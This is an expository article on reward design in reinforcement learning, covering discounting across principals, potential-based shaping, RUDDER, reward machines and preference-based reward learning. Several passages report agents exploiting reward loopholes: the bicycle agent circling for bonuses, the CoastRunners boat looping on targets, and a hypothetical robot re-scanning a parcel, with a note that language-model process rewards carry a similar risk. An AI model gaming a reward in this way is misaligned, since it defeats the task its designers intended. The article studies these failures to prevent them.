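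If the first principal values two futures equally and the second values them differently by an amount D, the combined values differ by w₂D. The recursion for the combined value requires that putting the same step in front of both futures multiplies this difference by γ_c. But the second principal's difference becomes γ₂D, so the combined difference becomes w₂γ₂D. Therefore γ_c = γ₂. Exchanging the principals gives γ_c = γ₁. The two principals must then have the same discount, although the method was supposed to work for any principals. In the work and play example, the combined discount would have to be both 0.9 and 0.5.

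If Alice and Bob have equal discount factors, the conflict disappears and adding their rewards works. A designer could impose one discount factor on everyone, and Pitis asks whether some objective time preference might justify this. But the robot would then serve preferences that Alice or Bob doesn't have. Pitis acknowledges debate over time consistency and the independence condition on risk. His solution keeps the listed requirements and drops the assumption that the past doesn't matter.

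### Rewards that take past choices into account

Pitis has the agent multiply each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after each step. Play and work both start with a weight of 1. After one step, play's weight is 0.5 and work's is 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent works, as it planned.

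The reward for playing therefore depends on the past as well as on the latest action. Adding one number per objective to the state makes the reward Markov again. The theorem doesn't determine the combined discount factor. Any choice works if the agent rescales all the weights to match, and Pitis regards the choice as a question of values that he doesn't settle.

Over time, the most patient objective, the one with the highest discount factor, comes to outweigh the others. If the factors are 0.9 for work and 0.5 for play, the weight of work relative to play grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 per step, so after ten steps it is about 357 times as large. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) studies one agent that acts for several principals with different rewards and discount factors. The paper assumes that neighbouring discount factors λ₁ > λ₂ are not too close together,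 and measures their closeness by 1/(λ₁/λ₂ − 1). For 0.99 and 0.98 this is 98, roughly the number of steps it takes the more patient principal's relative weight to grow by a factor of 2.7.

Perfect time consistency also gives the first step complete control over the future. This prevents procrastination but is unattractive if preferences change or if later steps represent later generations. Pitis considers scoring policies by their average value over the states they visit, which treats all moments equally. Under this score, the agent would choose to work forever, for a value of 3.00, even though playing once at the start would raise the value to 3.20 and leave later steps no worse off.

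He proposes a compromise called historical discounting. At each step, the new weight is η times the updated old weight plus (1 − η) times the objective's current initial weight. At η = 1 the agent keeps to its first plan, and at η = 0 it starts afresh at every step. He tests this on a case in which tastes shift over the first ten steps from ordinary play to occasional play, which earns 0.5 only if the agent has not played in the previous nine steps.

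| η | What the agent does | Value judged from the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.98, the agent gives up only 0.002 of the value judged from the first step, and still adopts the later preference after about fifty steps. This works because rewards in the distant future count for so little when judged from the first step. Committing the agent to its plan for a fixed number of steps and then starting afresh has a similar effect, but in the original example the agent would play again at every restart.

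## Moving rewards in time without changing the best policy

An agent can also put off its goal forever because it collects too much reward along the way. Many tasks give a reward only at the end, and an agent that starts by acting mostly at random may rarely reach it. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. If the agent can collect the same small reward repeatedly, the total can exceed the reward for finishing.

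### Bonuses that an agent can collect repeatedly

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. For the balancing task, the agent chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight, and its only feedback was a penalty for falling over. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a Danish magazine article, reports that learning took about 500 falls on average.

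The agent needed more guidance to reach the goal, so in their first experiments Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned the bonus on the half of each circle where it was heading towards the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduce the problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and the last move, into the goal, gives 100. The designer adds 3 for each move forward, so a forward move between positions now gives 2 and a backward move still gives −1. A round trip between two neighbouring positions now gives a total of 1 instead of −2.

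| Run from the first position, undiscounted | No bonus | 3 for each forward move | 3 for each forward move, −3 for each backward move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One round trip, then the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten round trips, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the forward bonus alone, each extra round trip raises the return, so an undiscounted agent has no best moment to finish. Discounting can stop the loop if γ is low enough. In the position just before the goal, the agent can earn 100 immediately or shuttle back and forth forever with rewards of −1, 2, −1, 2, ..., which are worth (2γ − 1)/(1 − γ²). This is 49 at γ = 0.99 and 499 at γ = 0.999, with the break-even point at about 0.995. The agent therefore finishes at γ = 0.99 but shuttles at γ = 0.999, and testing the bonus only at γ = 0.99 would not reveal the problem.

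The boat race in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) had the same kind of loop, in a game the researchers had not designed. Players of CoastRunners are meant to finish a course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but they score points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI used the game to test learning methods and assumed the score would reflect progress in the race. Its agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after each hit. It circled there, timing its turns to hit the targets as they reappeared, and never finished the course. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

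### Bonuses that cancel

The last column of the table charges the agent 3 for each move backwards. Every total in that column is exactly 9 higher than without a bonus, so the three runs keep their original order. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general method. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following bonus to the reward for a move from s to s′:

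F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. Over three steps the discounted bonuses are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once with the same weight, so the sum is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After n steps it is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent took. If the episode ends in a state with a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) is left. In an endless task with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, γⁿΦ(sₙ) approaches zero as n grows, so the sum approaches −Φ(s₀).

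The value of every policy from state s therefore changes by −Φ(s). The values of all actions in a state change by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen points out that the method also preserves near-optimal policies, since it shifts the values of all policies equally. This helps with agents that never quite reach the optimum.

In the bicycle example, suitable potentials for the four positions are −9, −6, −3 and 0, with 0 for the goal. At γ = 1 they give exactly the bonuses of 3 and −3 in the table. At γ = 0.99, moving back from the fourth position to the third gives 0.99 × (−3) − 0 = −2.97, and returning gives 0 − (−3) = 3. The second bonus comes one step later, so the discounted total for the loop is −2.97 + 0.99 × 3 = 0. A loop from another position leaves a small remainder, such as about 0.06 from the third. The discounted total over the whole run still depends only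 on the starting position. From the first position it is 9, whether the agent rides straight to the goal or moves back and forth forever.

Course slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, an agent can't gain extra reward by repeating a loop if the bonuses around every closed loop add up to zero. A generalisation of this rule is necessary and sufficient for leaving the best policy unchanged. Suppose instead that the bonuses around one loop add up to 1. If the loop carries no penalty and the goal is worth 10, eleven rounds earn more than reaching the goal. If the bonuses add up to −1, an agent on patrol would stop making a round whose true reward is 0.5. A designer who doesn't know the environment can't rule out either case.

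With more knowledge of the task, other reward changes can also preserve the best policy. For example, lowering the reward for an action that was never worth taking does not change it, even though the reward change need not come from a potential. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

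DeepMind (2020) describes the targets in the boat race as shaping rewards that were not potential-based. That explains the circling, but making the target rewards cancel wouldn't have been enough to get the boat to the finish. Potential-based bonuses don't change which policy is best under the remaining rewards. If the targets are the only source of points, finishing is worth no more than drifting once their rewards cancel. The designer would also need to add a reward for finishing. OpenAI treats the case as a badly chosen measure of success and suggests learning from human demonstrations or feedback, since most people would complete the course.

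### Choosing the potential

The theorem holds for any potential, but some help much more than others. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. Every state then has an optimal value of 0 after shaping, so the agent can tell a good action from a bad one by the next step alone. A designer who knew these values would hardly need to train the agent, so in practice the potential is a rough estimate of them.

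Ng and colleagues tested this in a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and the agent must cross from one corner to the opposite one. The agent moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. It gets about 0.8 squares closer to the goal per step, so a square 8 moves away takes about 10 steps and has a potential of −8/0.8 = −10. They also tried half this potential to see how a less accurate estimate performed.

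In a second grid, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was −((5 − n − 0.5)/5)t, where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the travel time. With t = 10, the first flag raises the potential from −9 to −7, a bonus of 2. The agent cannot earn this bonus twice, because the state records how many flags it has and the number never goes down. Recording which targets the boat had already hit would have stopped it from scoring repeatedly in the lagoon.

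In Q-learning with a separate estimate for each action in each state, an agent that adds Φ(s) to its initial estimates and receives no shaping bonuses makes the same corrections as one that receives them. A misleading potential therefore acts like a bad starting guess and lengthens training, possibly by a lot. Shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but an agent with limited training may stop before it finds that policy.

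### Mismatched discounts and shortened runs

The cancellation requires the γ in the bonus to equal the γ in the agent's return. Suppose the bonus uses a different factor β. When the agent enters a state at step t, it receives βΦ at weight γ^(t−1), and when it leaves one step later it pays Φ at weight γᵗ. Each intermediate state then leaves a remainder of

γ^(t−1)(β − γ)Φ(s)

The agent gains reward on every step in a state with a positive potential if β is larger than γ, and loses reward if β is smaller.

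Suppose the parcel robot is next to a goal worth 100, and the designer has overestimated its value and set the potential to 120. If the robot's return and the shaping bonus both use γ = 0.99, waiting gives a bonus of 0.99 × 120 − 120 = −1.2 per step, which adds up to a discounted total of −120 if the robot waits for ever. Finishing gives 100 − 120 = −20, so the robot finishes, and finishing is better than waiting by 100, as it was before shaping. If the designer leaves γ out of the bonus, waiting gives 0 and finishing still gives −20, so the robot waits for ever. A designer who raises γ during training has to raise it in the shaping bonus too.

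The same robot would wait forever if both factors were 1. For undiscounted tasks, the theorem excludes this case by assuming that every policy reaches the end state with probability 1. It also requires the end state to have a potential of 0. In Klassen's undiscounted example, the goal has a potential of 9, but this doesn't change the best policy because every run ends there and gets the same extra amount. In a task with several possible endings, different potentials for success and failure would change their relative value.

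Training programs often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, which can leave the last potential in the return. Suppose the robot starts in a state with a potential of 0 and has ten steps. It can collect a parcel worth 5 and end in a state with a potential of 0, or drive up to a large delivery that it has no time to make, where the potential is 9. Without shaping, these runs return 5 and 0. With undiscounted shaping, they return 5 and 9, so the robot learns to drive up to the delivery instead of collecting the parcel.

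The right correction depends on why the run stops. If the time limit is part of the task, the designer should treat the cut-off as an end state with a potential of 0. The last bonus then cancels everything the robot gained from approaching the delivery. If the limit exists only to keep training episodes short, the agent should add its estimate of the value from the last state onward. Under shaping, the correct estimate is lower by Φ(sₙ), which again cancels the leftover potential.

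### Moving the reward itself

Shaping leaves the original reward where it was, but in *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) propose moving a delayed reward from the end of the episode to the steps that caused it. Without this change, an agent that learns by one-step corrections has to pass the reward back through every step in between. They prove that the number of updates needed to correct the initial errors grows exponentially with the delay. Averaging complete returns avoids this problem, but the averages are noisy because each return also contains the effects of everything else in the episode.

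Two decision processes are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return from the start in both. A stricter version requires the same expected return for every episode. The proof that redistribution preserves the best policies relies on the undiscounted sum. Moving rewards around within an episode doesn't change that sum, so each policy's average over episodes stays the same, and so does the ranking of policies.

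Equivalence does not determine which steps should receive the reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues define an optimal redistribution as one in which, after any step, the expected sum of the remaining rewards is zero. They prove that this holds when each step's reward equals the change in expected return since the previous step, q(sₜ, aₜ) − q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), where q(s, a) is the expected original return after taking action a in state s.

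Suppose the parcel robot earns 4 at the end of a five-step run if its parcel arrives, and 0 if it doesn't. It charges fully at step one, which gives it a 75% chance of success and an expected return of 3. The next two steps don't affect its chances. At step four it reaches a lift, which works three times out of four.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return if the lift works | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
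| Redistributed reward | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected return if the lift fails | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Redistributed reward | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

The rewards add up to 4 in a successful run and 0 in a failed one, as before. After step one, the expected reward from the rest of the run is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. If skipping the charge gave an expected return of 1, the first reward would be 1 instead of 3, and the robot could learn the benefit of charging from that step alone, which reduces credit assignment to averaging immediate rewards.

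The redistributed reward depends on the previous step as well as the latest one. This doesn't change which action is best, because the new action values differ from the original ones by an amount that depends only on the state.

Potential-based shaping can leave an expected future reward of zero, as an optimal redistribution does, if the potential is set to the value of each state under the current policy. This follows from the identity in Klassen's slides. Arjona-Medina and colleagues' claim that shaping cannot achieve an optimal redistribution because it keeps the original reward is therefore too broad. In practice, a fixed potential has to be available before training and becomes outdated as the policy improves, whereas their program learns its redistribution from completed episodes.

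### How RUDDER learns where rewards belong

The program uses an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence and keeps a memory of it. After every step, the network predicts the final return, and the change from the previous prediction becomes the reward for that step. These rewards add up to the last prediction. If that differs from the actual return, the program adds the difference as a correction after the final step, so the total reward still equals the actual return.

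A network that reads only the current state can often predict the return from the last few states, because these record what the agent achieved earlier. It may assign the reward to the final steps and none to the actions that earned it. To prevent this, RUDDER gives the network the differences between successive steps. A network without memory also has to predict the return afresh at every step, so small changes in its errors look like progress or setbacks and produce false rewards. An LSTM can avoid this by keeping its prediction unchanged until something relevant happens.

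Arjona-Medina and colleagues built three small tasks to expose the weaknesses of other methods, and measured how many episodes each method needed to reach 90% of the best expected return. In the first, an agent could approach a bomb and try to defuse it, or run away at once. Defusing it earned a reward of 1,000 with probability 0.5, but only at the end of the episode, and every move towards the bomb carried a small immediate penalty. Over 100 trials, RUDDER was faster at every delay than one-step methods, methods that average complete returns, and tree search. In the second task, random later rewards obscured the effect of a single early choice, and RUDDER was again faster than the other methods.

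The third task compared RUDDER with potential-based reward shaping. An agent made 20 moves on a grid, and only the first two affected its rewards. Going up and then right gave a reward of -50 at step two and 150 at step 20, for a total of 100. Any other start gave 50 at step two and nothing later. RUDDER learned the task faster than standard potential-based shaping and two variants, each tested with three different potentials derived from the redistribution. These tasks show that RUDDER solves the problem it was designed for, but they were chosen for that purpose.

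The Atari results are a broader test and less one-sided. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, and compared it with a PPO baseline that had the same exploration method and reward scaling. They trained on 52 games for 200 million frames each. RUDDER learned faster than the baseline on 32 games and slower on 20, and its final score was higher on 29 and lower on 23. If each game were a coin toss, RUDDER would finish ahead on at least 29 about a quarter of the time. RUDDER improved scores considerably in Bowling, Solaris, Venture and Seaquest, four games selected for their delayed rewards. In Bowling, it moved the reward from the end of the episode to the actions that steered the ball. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that RUDDER may not help when rewards aren't delayed, because training the extra network takes time, and that it has difficulty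 with very long sequences.

### Moving rewards when γ is below 1

All these experiments used γ = 1. With discounting, moving a reward to an earlier step makes it worth more, so the equivalence fails. In the third task at γ = 0.9, the rewards at steps 2 and 20 have weights of 0.9 and 0.9¹⁹ = 0.135. The table compares the original rewards with a redistribution that moves the whole 150 to step 2.

| Return at γ = 0.9 | Up, then right | Any other start |
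|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | −45 + 20.3 = −24.7 | 45 |
| 150 moved to step 2, unchanged | 90 | 45 |
| 150 moved to step 2, rescaled to 22.5 | −24.7 | 45 |

An agent with γ = 0.9 should reject the delayed reward, but moving that reward to an earlier step without rescaling it makes the agent accept. A reward moved from step j to step i must be multiplied by γ^(j−i) to preserve the discounted return. Here the factor is 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.150, which reduces 150 to 22.5. The same formula increases a reward that moves to a later step.

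Whether the designer should rescale depends on the purpose of the discount. If early rewards matter more, rescaling is necessary. If γ is below 1 only to stabilise training and the real objective is the undiscounted sum, it is better to leave the redistributed rewards unscaled. At γ = 0.9, the unscaled rewards lead the agent to the choice worth 100 in total, which it would have rejected under the original rewards. With an optimal redistribution, the expected value of each later reward is zero, so its weight doesn't matter, and the agent ranks its actions as an undiscounted agent would.

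### Later methods and their errors

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes several simpler ways of dividing up a reward that arrives at the end of an episode. The crudest gives every step an equal share, but steps that occur mainly in good episodes still end up with higher average rewards. Another method trains a network to assign a reward to each step so that the rewards for an episode add up to its return. A third fits the return from a random selection of steps, which reduces the computation but gives a less accurate estimate.

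Their own method cuts an episode in two and learns a score for each part, so that the two scores add up to the return. It repeats this for many different cuts. A five-step episode can be cut in four places, so one return provides four constraints. The reward for the third step is the score of the first three steps minus the score of the first two. This reward still depends on the history, so a second network learns the average reward for each state and action over the histories that lead there.

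Because the scores only approximately add up to the return, Lin and colleagues claim that the resulting policy is "nearly optimal". They tested the method on simulated robot bodies and mazes, hiding all rewards until the end of the episode, and report that it learned faster and performed better than earlier decomposition methods. Their analysis also assumes that the final reward is a sum of hidden rewards for single steps, which isn't true for the robot judged by its worse-served customer.

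Even a redistribution with the correct total can be useless if it gives the reward too early. Suppose the robot's decision at step three determines whether it receives a reward of 4, but the program looks back over the finished episode and gives that reward at step one. Every policy has the same expected return as before, so the two tasks are return-equivalent. But most learning methods evaluate an action by the rewards that come after it. No reward comes after step three, so the robot cannot learn which decision to make there. Methods that predict the return step by step avoid this problem, because a prediction made at step one cannot use what happens at step three. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prefer them to methods that assign credit with hindsight, partly because hindsight can also make the rewards noisier.

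The total reward alone often doesn't determine how to divide it among the steps. If every successful delivery in the training data includes one scan of the parcel and one handover, the data fit any split of the total reward of 4 between them, including all of it for the scan. Suppose the network assigns 1 to the scan and 3 to the handover. A robot could then earn 10 by scanning the same parcel ten times without delivering anything. This is the same problem as in the bicycle example, except that nobody chose the bonus. Designers who give language models process rewards for intermediate steps run a similar risk.

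Further training on such episodes should lower the reward for scanning, since their true return is 0. RUDDER's correction would also give the robot a reward of -10 at the end of the run, bringing the total back to 0. But the correction is itself a delayed reward, so until the network improves, the robot has to learn from it slowly, which is the problem redistribution was meant to avoid.

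## Rewarding events for coming in the right order

State augmentation lets an agent learn to do things in sequence even if its return doesn't depend on the order of rewards. One bit of memory is enough for a simple errand, such as fetching coffee and then delivering it to an office.

### Coffee first, then the office

Suppose an office, a hall and a coffee machine stand in a row, with the hall in the middle. A robot starts in the hall and moves one place per step. The designer first rewards the two events separately, giving 0.5 for reaching the machine and 0.5 for reaching the office. If the robot goes to the machine, the hall, the office and the hall again, its rewards are 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0. If it visits the office first, it gets the same sequence of rewards, so the two trips have equal returns at every γ.

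Without discounting, any Markov reward gives these trips the same total, because they contain the same four moves in a different order. With discounting, a larger reward at the machine would favour going there first. But the robot would then collect the most reward by shuttling between the machine and the hall without ever delivering anything.

The designer therefore adds one bit to the state to record whether the robot has coffee. The bit starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the robot reaches the machine. Entering the office with the bit at 1 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other move earns 0. Three places and two values of the bit make six states, but the robot makes decisions in only four of them, because it is never at the machine without coffee and the episode ends when it reaches the office with coffee.

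| Place | Coffee | Move towards the office | Move towards the machine | Best value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | No | To office without coffee, reward 0 | To machine with coffee, reward 0 | 0.81 |
| Office | No | Not possible | To hall without coffee, reward 0 | 0.73 |
| Machine | Yes | To hall with coffee, reward 0 | Not possible | 0.90 |
| Hall | Yes | Episode ends, reward 1 | To machine with coffee, reward 0 | 1.00 |

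The direct trip now earns 0, 0, 1. A robot that visits the office first has earned nothing after four steps and still has to deliver the coffee. The robot must follow the sequence to earn the reward, but at γ = 1 all four states have a value of 1, so it has no reason to hurry.

The robot also has to see the bit, because the best move in the hall depends on it. If the robot sees only its location and always makes the same move in the hall, it never completes the errand. Its best option is then to toss a fair coin each time it is in the hall, which gives an expected return of 0.57 at γ = 0.9, compared with 0.81 when it sees the bit.

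*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes the same problem in a robot that should make coffee only on request. Depending on how often people ask and how much coffee costs to make, the robot may learn to always make it or never make it, regardless of what the user wants. Adding a variable that records whether an order is still open fixes this.

### Writing the order as a formula

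Choosing the right bits by hand gets difficult as tasks grow. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) automated the choice for decision processes whose reward can depend on the whole history of states. A designer can't list a reward for every history, so the designer attaches rewards to formulas in a temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with extra operators such as "previously" (at the last step), "once" (at some time up to now) and "since". At each step the agent receives the sum of the rewards for the formulas that are true then.

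Similar formulas can reward quite different behaviour. In the table, O means the robot is in the office and C means it is at the coffee machine.

| Formula | When it pays |
|---|---|
| O and once C | At every step in the office after the first coffee |
| O and previously (not O since C) | On the first arrival in the office after each coffee |
| O and not previously once O | On the first arrival in the office, with or without coffee |

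With the first formula, the robot could fetch one coffee and then collect the reward for as long as it stayed in the office. The second formula prevents this and still rewards each new delivery.

Formulas can also reward speed without discounting. Bacchus and colleagues attach separate rewards to meeting a request within one step, within two and within three. If each reward is worth 1, a response earns 3 after one step, 2 after two steps, 1 after three steps and nothing after that.

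Their algorithm splits a formula into a part about the present and a part about the previous step. "Once C" is true now if C is true now or if "once C" was true one step ago. "A since B" is true now if B is true now, or if A is true now and "A since B" was true one step ago. A program can therefore store one bit for each part about the previous step and update it as each new state arrives. Adding these bits to the state produces an ordinary Markov decision process in which every policy keeps its original value, so standard planning methods can solve it.

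Adding m bits can multiply the number of states by up to 2ᵐ. The coffee errand needs one bit, but a formula about what was true ten steps ago may need one bit for each of the last ten steps, which can multiply the number of states by 1,024. In the worst case, even the smallest equivalent process grows exponentially with the length of the formulas. A follow-up paper, *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1997), presents methods that keep the bits as separate variables and never list every combined state.

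In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011, first version 2006), Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues present what they describe as the first reported software for such problems, and add a method that works forwards. The designer writes an instruction such as "give no reward until p first becomes true, then give it once", and the program carries the instruction along with the state. The instruction stays unchanged until p becomes true, when the program gives the reward and drops the instruction. This method creates enlarged states only as the search reaches them, but it may keep distinctions that turn out not to matter, because it doesn't look ahead.

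In experiments by Thiébaux and colleagues, removing irrelevant distinctions before solving the problem was almost always worthwhile. The simplest translation, which tracks every part of every formula, often did worse by a factor of ten. The method with separate variables typically handled the largest problems, but it sometimes needed too much memory for conditions that depended on events many steps earlier. The software also came second in one track of an international planning competition. Thiébaux and colleagues cite that result as evidence of how well it handles ordinary Markov rewards, so the result is little evidence of how well it handles rewards that depend on the order of events.

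### Reward machines

These planning methods need a model of the environment, which a reinforcement learning agent usually lacks. But somebody had to program the agent's reward function, so *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) proposes showing the agent that function's structure. A reward machine has a finite set of machine states, a rule for moving between them when certain events occur, and a rule that sets the reward in each state. The coffee errand needs one machine state for "no coffee yet", one for "has coffee" and one for the end. A separate function detects the events, and the agent chooses its actions using both the environment state and the machine state.

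The number of combined states is at most the number of environment states times the number of machine states. Tracking a fixed order takes relatively few machine states. Ten errands in a set order need eleven, one for each number of errands completed so far. If the robot may do the ten errands in any order and gets its reward when all are complete, the machine needs a state for each possible set of remaining errands, or 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states.

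*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) compares several ways of using this structure. The baseline runs an ordinary learning algorithm on the combined states. The main improvement, called counterfactual experiences, works out after every move what would have happened in each of the other machine states. Suppose the robot walks from the hall to the office without coffee and earns nothing. The program can calculate that the same move with coffee would have earned 1, so it adds that experience to the training data. The robot can therefore learn the way to the office before it has found the coffee machine. This method still converges to an optimal policy if it keeps a separate estimate for each state and action. It assumes that the machine state doesn't affect how the environment behaves. If a full cup slowed the robot down, the cup would have to be part of the environment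 state.

Another method learns a separate policy for each move between machine states, plus a higher-level policy that chooses among them. This often speeds up learning, but each policy doesn't account for what comes after its own subgoal. Suppose one coffee machine is 3 steps from the robot and 10 from the office, while another is 5 steps from the robot and 4 from the office. The policy for getting coffee picks the machine nearer the robot, so the whole trip takes 13 steps instead of 9.

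The paper also derives shaping bonuses from the machine. In the coffee task, breaking one of the office's decorations ends the episode without reward. At γ = 0.9, before the robot has coffee, the shaped reward is 0.09 for each step without progress and 0.9 for breaking a decoration. Breaking a decoration gives the robot no advantage despite the larger bonus, because wandering forever brings the same discounted total, 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9.

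The experiments covered two grid worlds, a box of moving coloured balls and a simulated running robot with six joints. Several tasks required a strict sequence, such as touching a red, then a green, then a blue ball without touching any other colour. Counterfactual experiences beat the baseline in all of them and led to the best policies in all but one. When the running robot had to go back and forth between two points, it completed about nine laps per episode with counterfactual experiences and about six with separate policies, which made it reach each turning point at full speed and overshoot. The baseline was still no better than random after 30 million steps.

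On a long run through five checkpoints with a reward only at the last, the separate policies did best, because running fast to one checkpoint also prepares the agent well for the next. Shaping helped most methods in the grid worlds but not in the continuous tasks. Both improved methods need more computation because they make several updates for each step of experience.

These results are from 2020 and earlier and use the learning algorithms of that time. Follow-up work has mostly dealt with how to build reward machines and what they can express. According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, *LTL and Beyond* (2019) argues that programs can translate many specification languages into reward machines. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) builds the machine from the agent's experience, so that the machine also serves as memory when the agent can't see the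 whole state.

A finite machine can count up to a fixed limit but not indefinitely. It can reward an even number of steps, which the temporal logic of Bacchus and colleagues can't express, but it can't check for equal numbers of steps left and right in runs of any length. A pushdown automaton, which adds a stack to a finite machine, can. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses pushdown automata to define rewards.

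### Learning what to remember

A designer who can't say which events matter can let the agent develop its own memory. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) give the agent a memory with a fixed number of possible values. At each step, one network picks the next memory value based on the previous value, the last action and the new observation. A second network picks an action based only on the memory value.

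Training uses a form of REINFORCE for both choices, so later rewards reinforce memory changes as well as actions. Two memory values would be enough for the coffee task. If the robot happened to switch values at the coffee machine and then went to the office, the reward would reinforce both the switch and the move. The robot would first have to complete the errand by chance to get that reward, and a reward machine with counterfactual experiences reduces this difficulty.

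Kar and colleagues prove that this update follows the gradient of the expected return even when rewards and observations depend on the whole history. Over K episodes, the average squared size of the gradient falls roughly in proportion to 1/√K, so learning settles, though possibly on a policy that is not the best. They tested the method on five tasks with ten random seeds each, and it outperformed two methods that build a memory by predicting future observations. Its learning curves fluctuated strongly in some tasks, which they attribute to noisy gradient estimates.

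The tasks mostly tested memory for hidden information. In one, the agent had to navigate a maze where some places looked identical, and in another it had to balance a pole while seeing only velocities. The theorem also covers rewards that depend on the order of events, but these experiments give only indirect evidence of how well the method would learn from such rewards.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

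All these methods assume that somebody can specify a reward for the sequence or provide one during training. A common alternative is to show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward function to their choices. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that nearly all recent work of this kind assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. For clips A and B, the usual model is

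P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(S_A − S_B)))

where S_A and S_B are the two sums. If they are 3 and 1, the model predicts that people choose A 88% of the time. Training looks for the rewards that make people's actual choices most likely.

This model doesn't account for where a clip ends. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the goal is five steps away. A clip with two steps towards the goal and a clip with two steps away from it both have a sum of −2, so the model predicts that each will be preferred half the time. Knox and colleagues also describe a clip of a car that is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet. This clip has a higher sum than one in which a car avoids a crash but gets scraped.

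They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far each action falls short of the best available one. The regret of a step is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), where V\* is the value of the state under the best policy and Q\* is the value of taking the chosen action and then following the best policy. The two steps towards the goal have a total regret of 0, and the two steps away have a total regret of 4 because they leave the agent seven steps from the goal instead of three. When negative regret replaces the sums, the same formula predicts that 98% of people prefer the clip that moves towards the goal.

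They prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the original. Comparisons based on summed rewards don't guarantee this, for example when runs can have different lengths. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the sums of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted preference between them doesn't change. But it can turn a penalty of 1 per step into a reward of 1, which gives an agent that should finish quickly a reason never to finish.

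Knox and colleagues also collected people's choices in a grid world. The regret model predicted these choices better than the sum did, and the rewards learned with it tended to produce better policies. This supports regret over the sum in a task whose best actions people can recognise, but it's weaker evidence for tasks in which the agent knows more than the people judging it.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) addresses this weakness. In its example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure and wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. The person therefore prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. A program built with the real layout, and on the assumption that the person knows that layout, can explain this choice only by inferring a large reward at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip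 by its bootstrapped return, the sum of its rewards plus the person's own estimate of the value of the final state. The program can then attribute the choice to the person's high estimate of the left edge's value, without treating the edge as a goal.

They prove that fitting this model recovers a reward function that ranks endless runs as the person does, if a reward function represents the person's long-run preferences and the person judges each clip by imagining a consistent continuation. The model also works if people judge by the plain sum, since the estimated values can then be zero. In their computational results, the model recovers the reward even when choices reflect false beliefs. The test with real people in Knox and colleagues' study compared only regret and the sum.

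### What the comparisons miss about order

None of these three models can learn a preference for coffee first from the two round trips. Both clips start and end in the hall and contain the same four moves, so they have the same sum, total regret and estimated final value.

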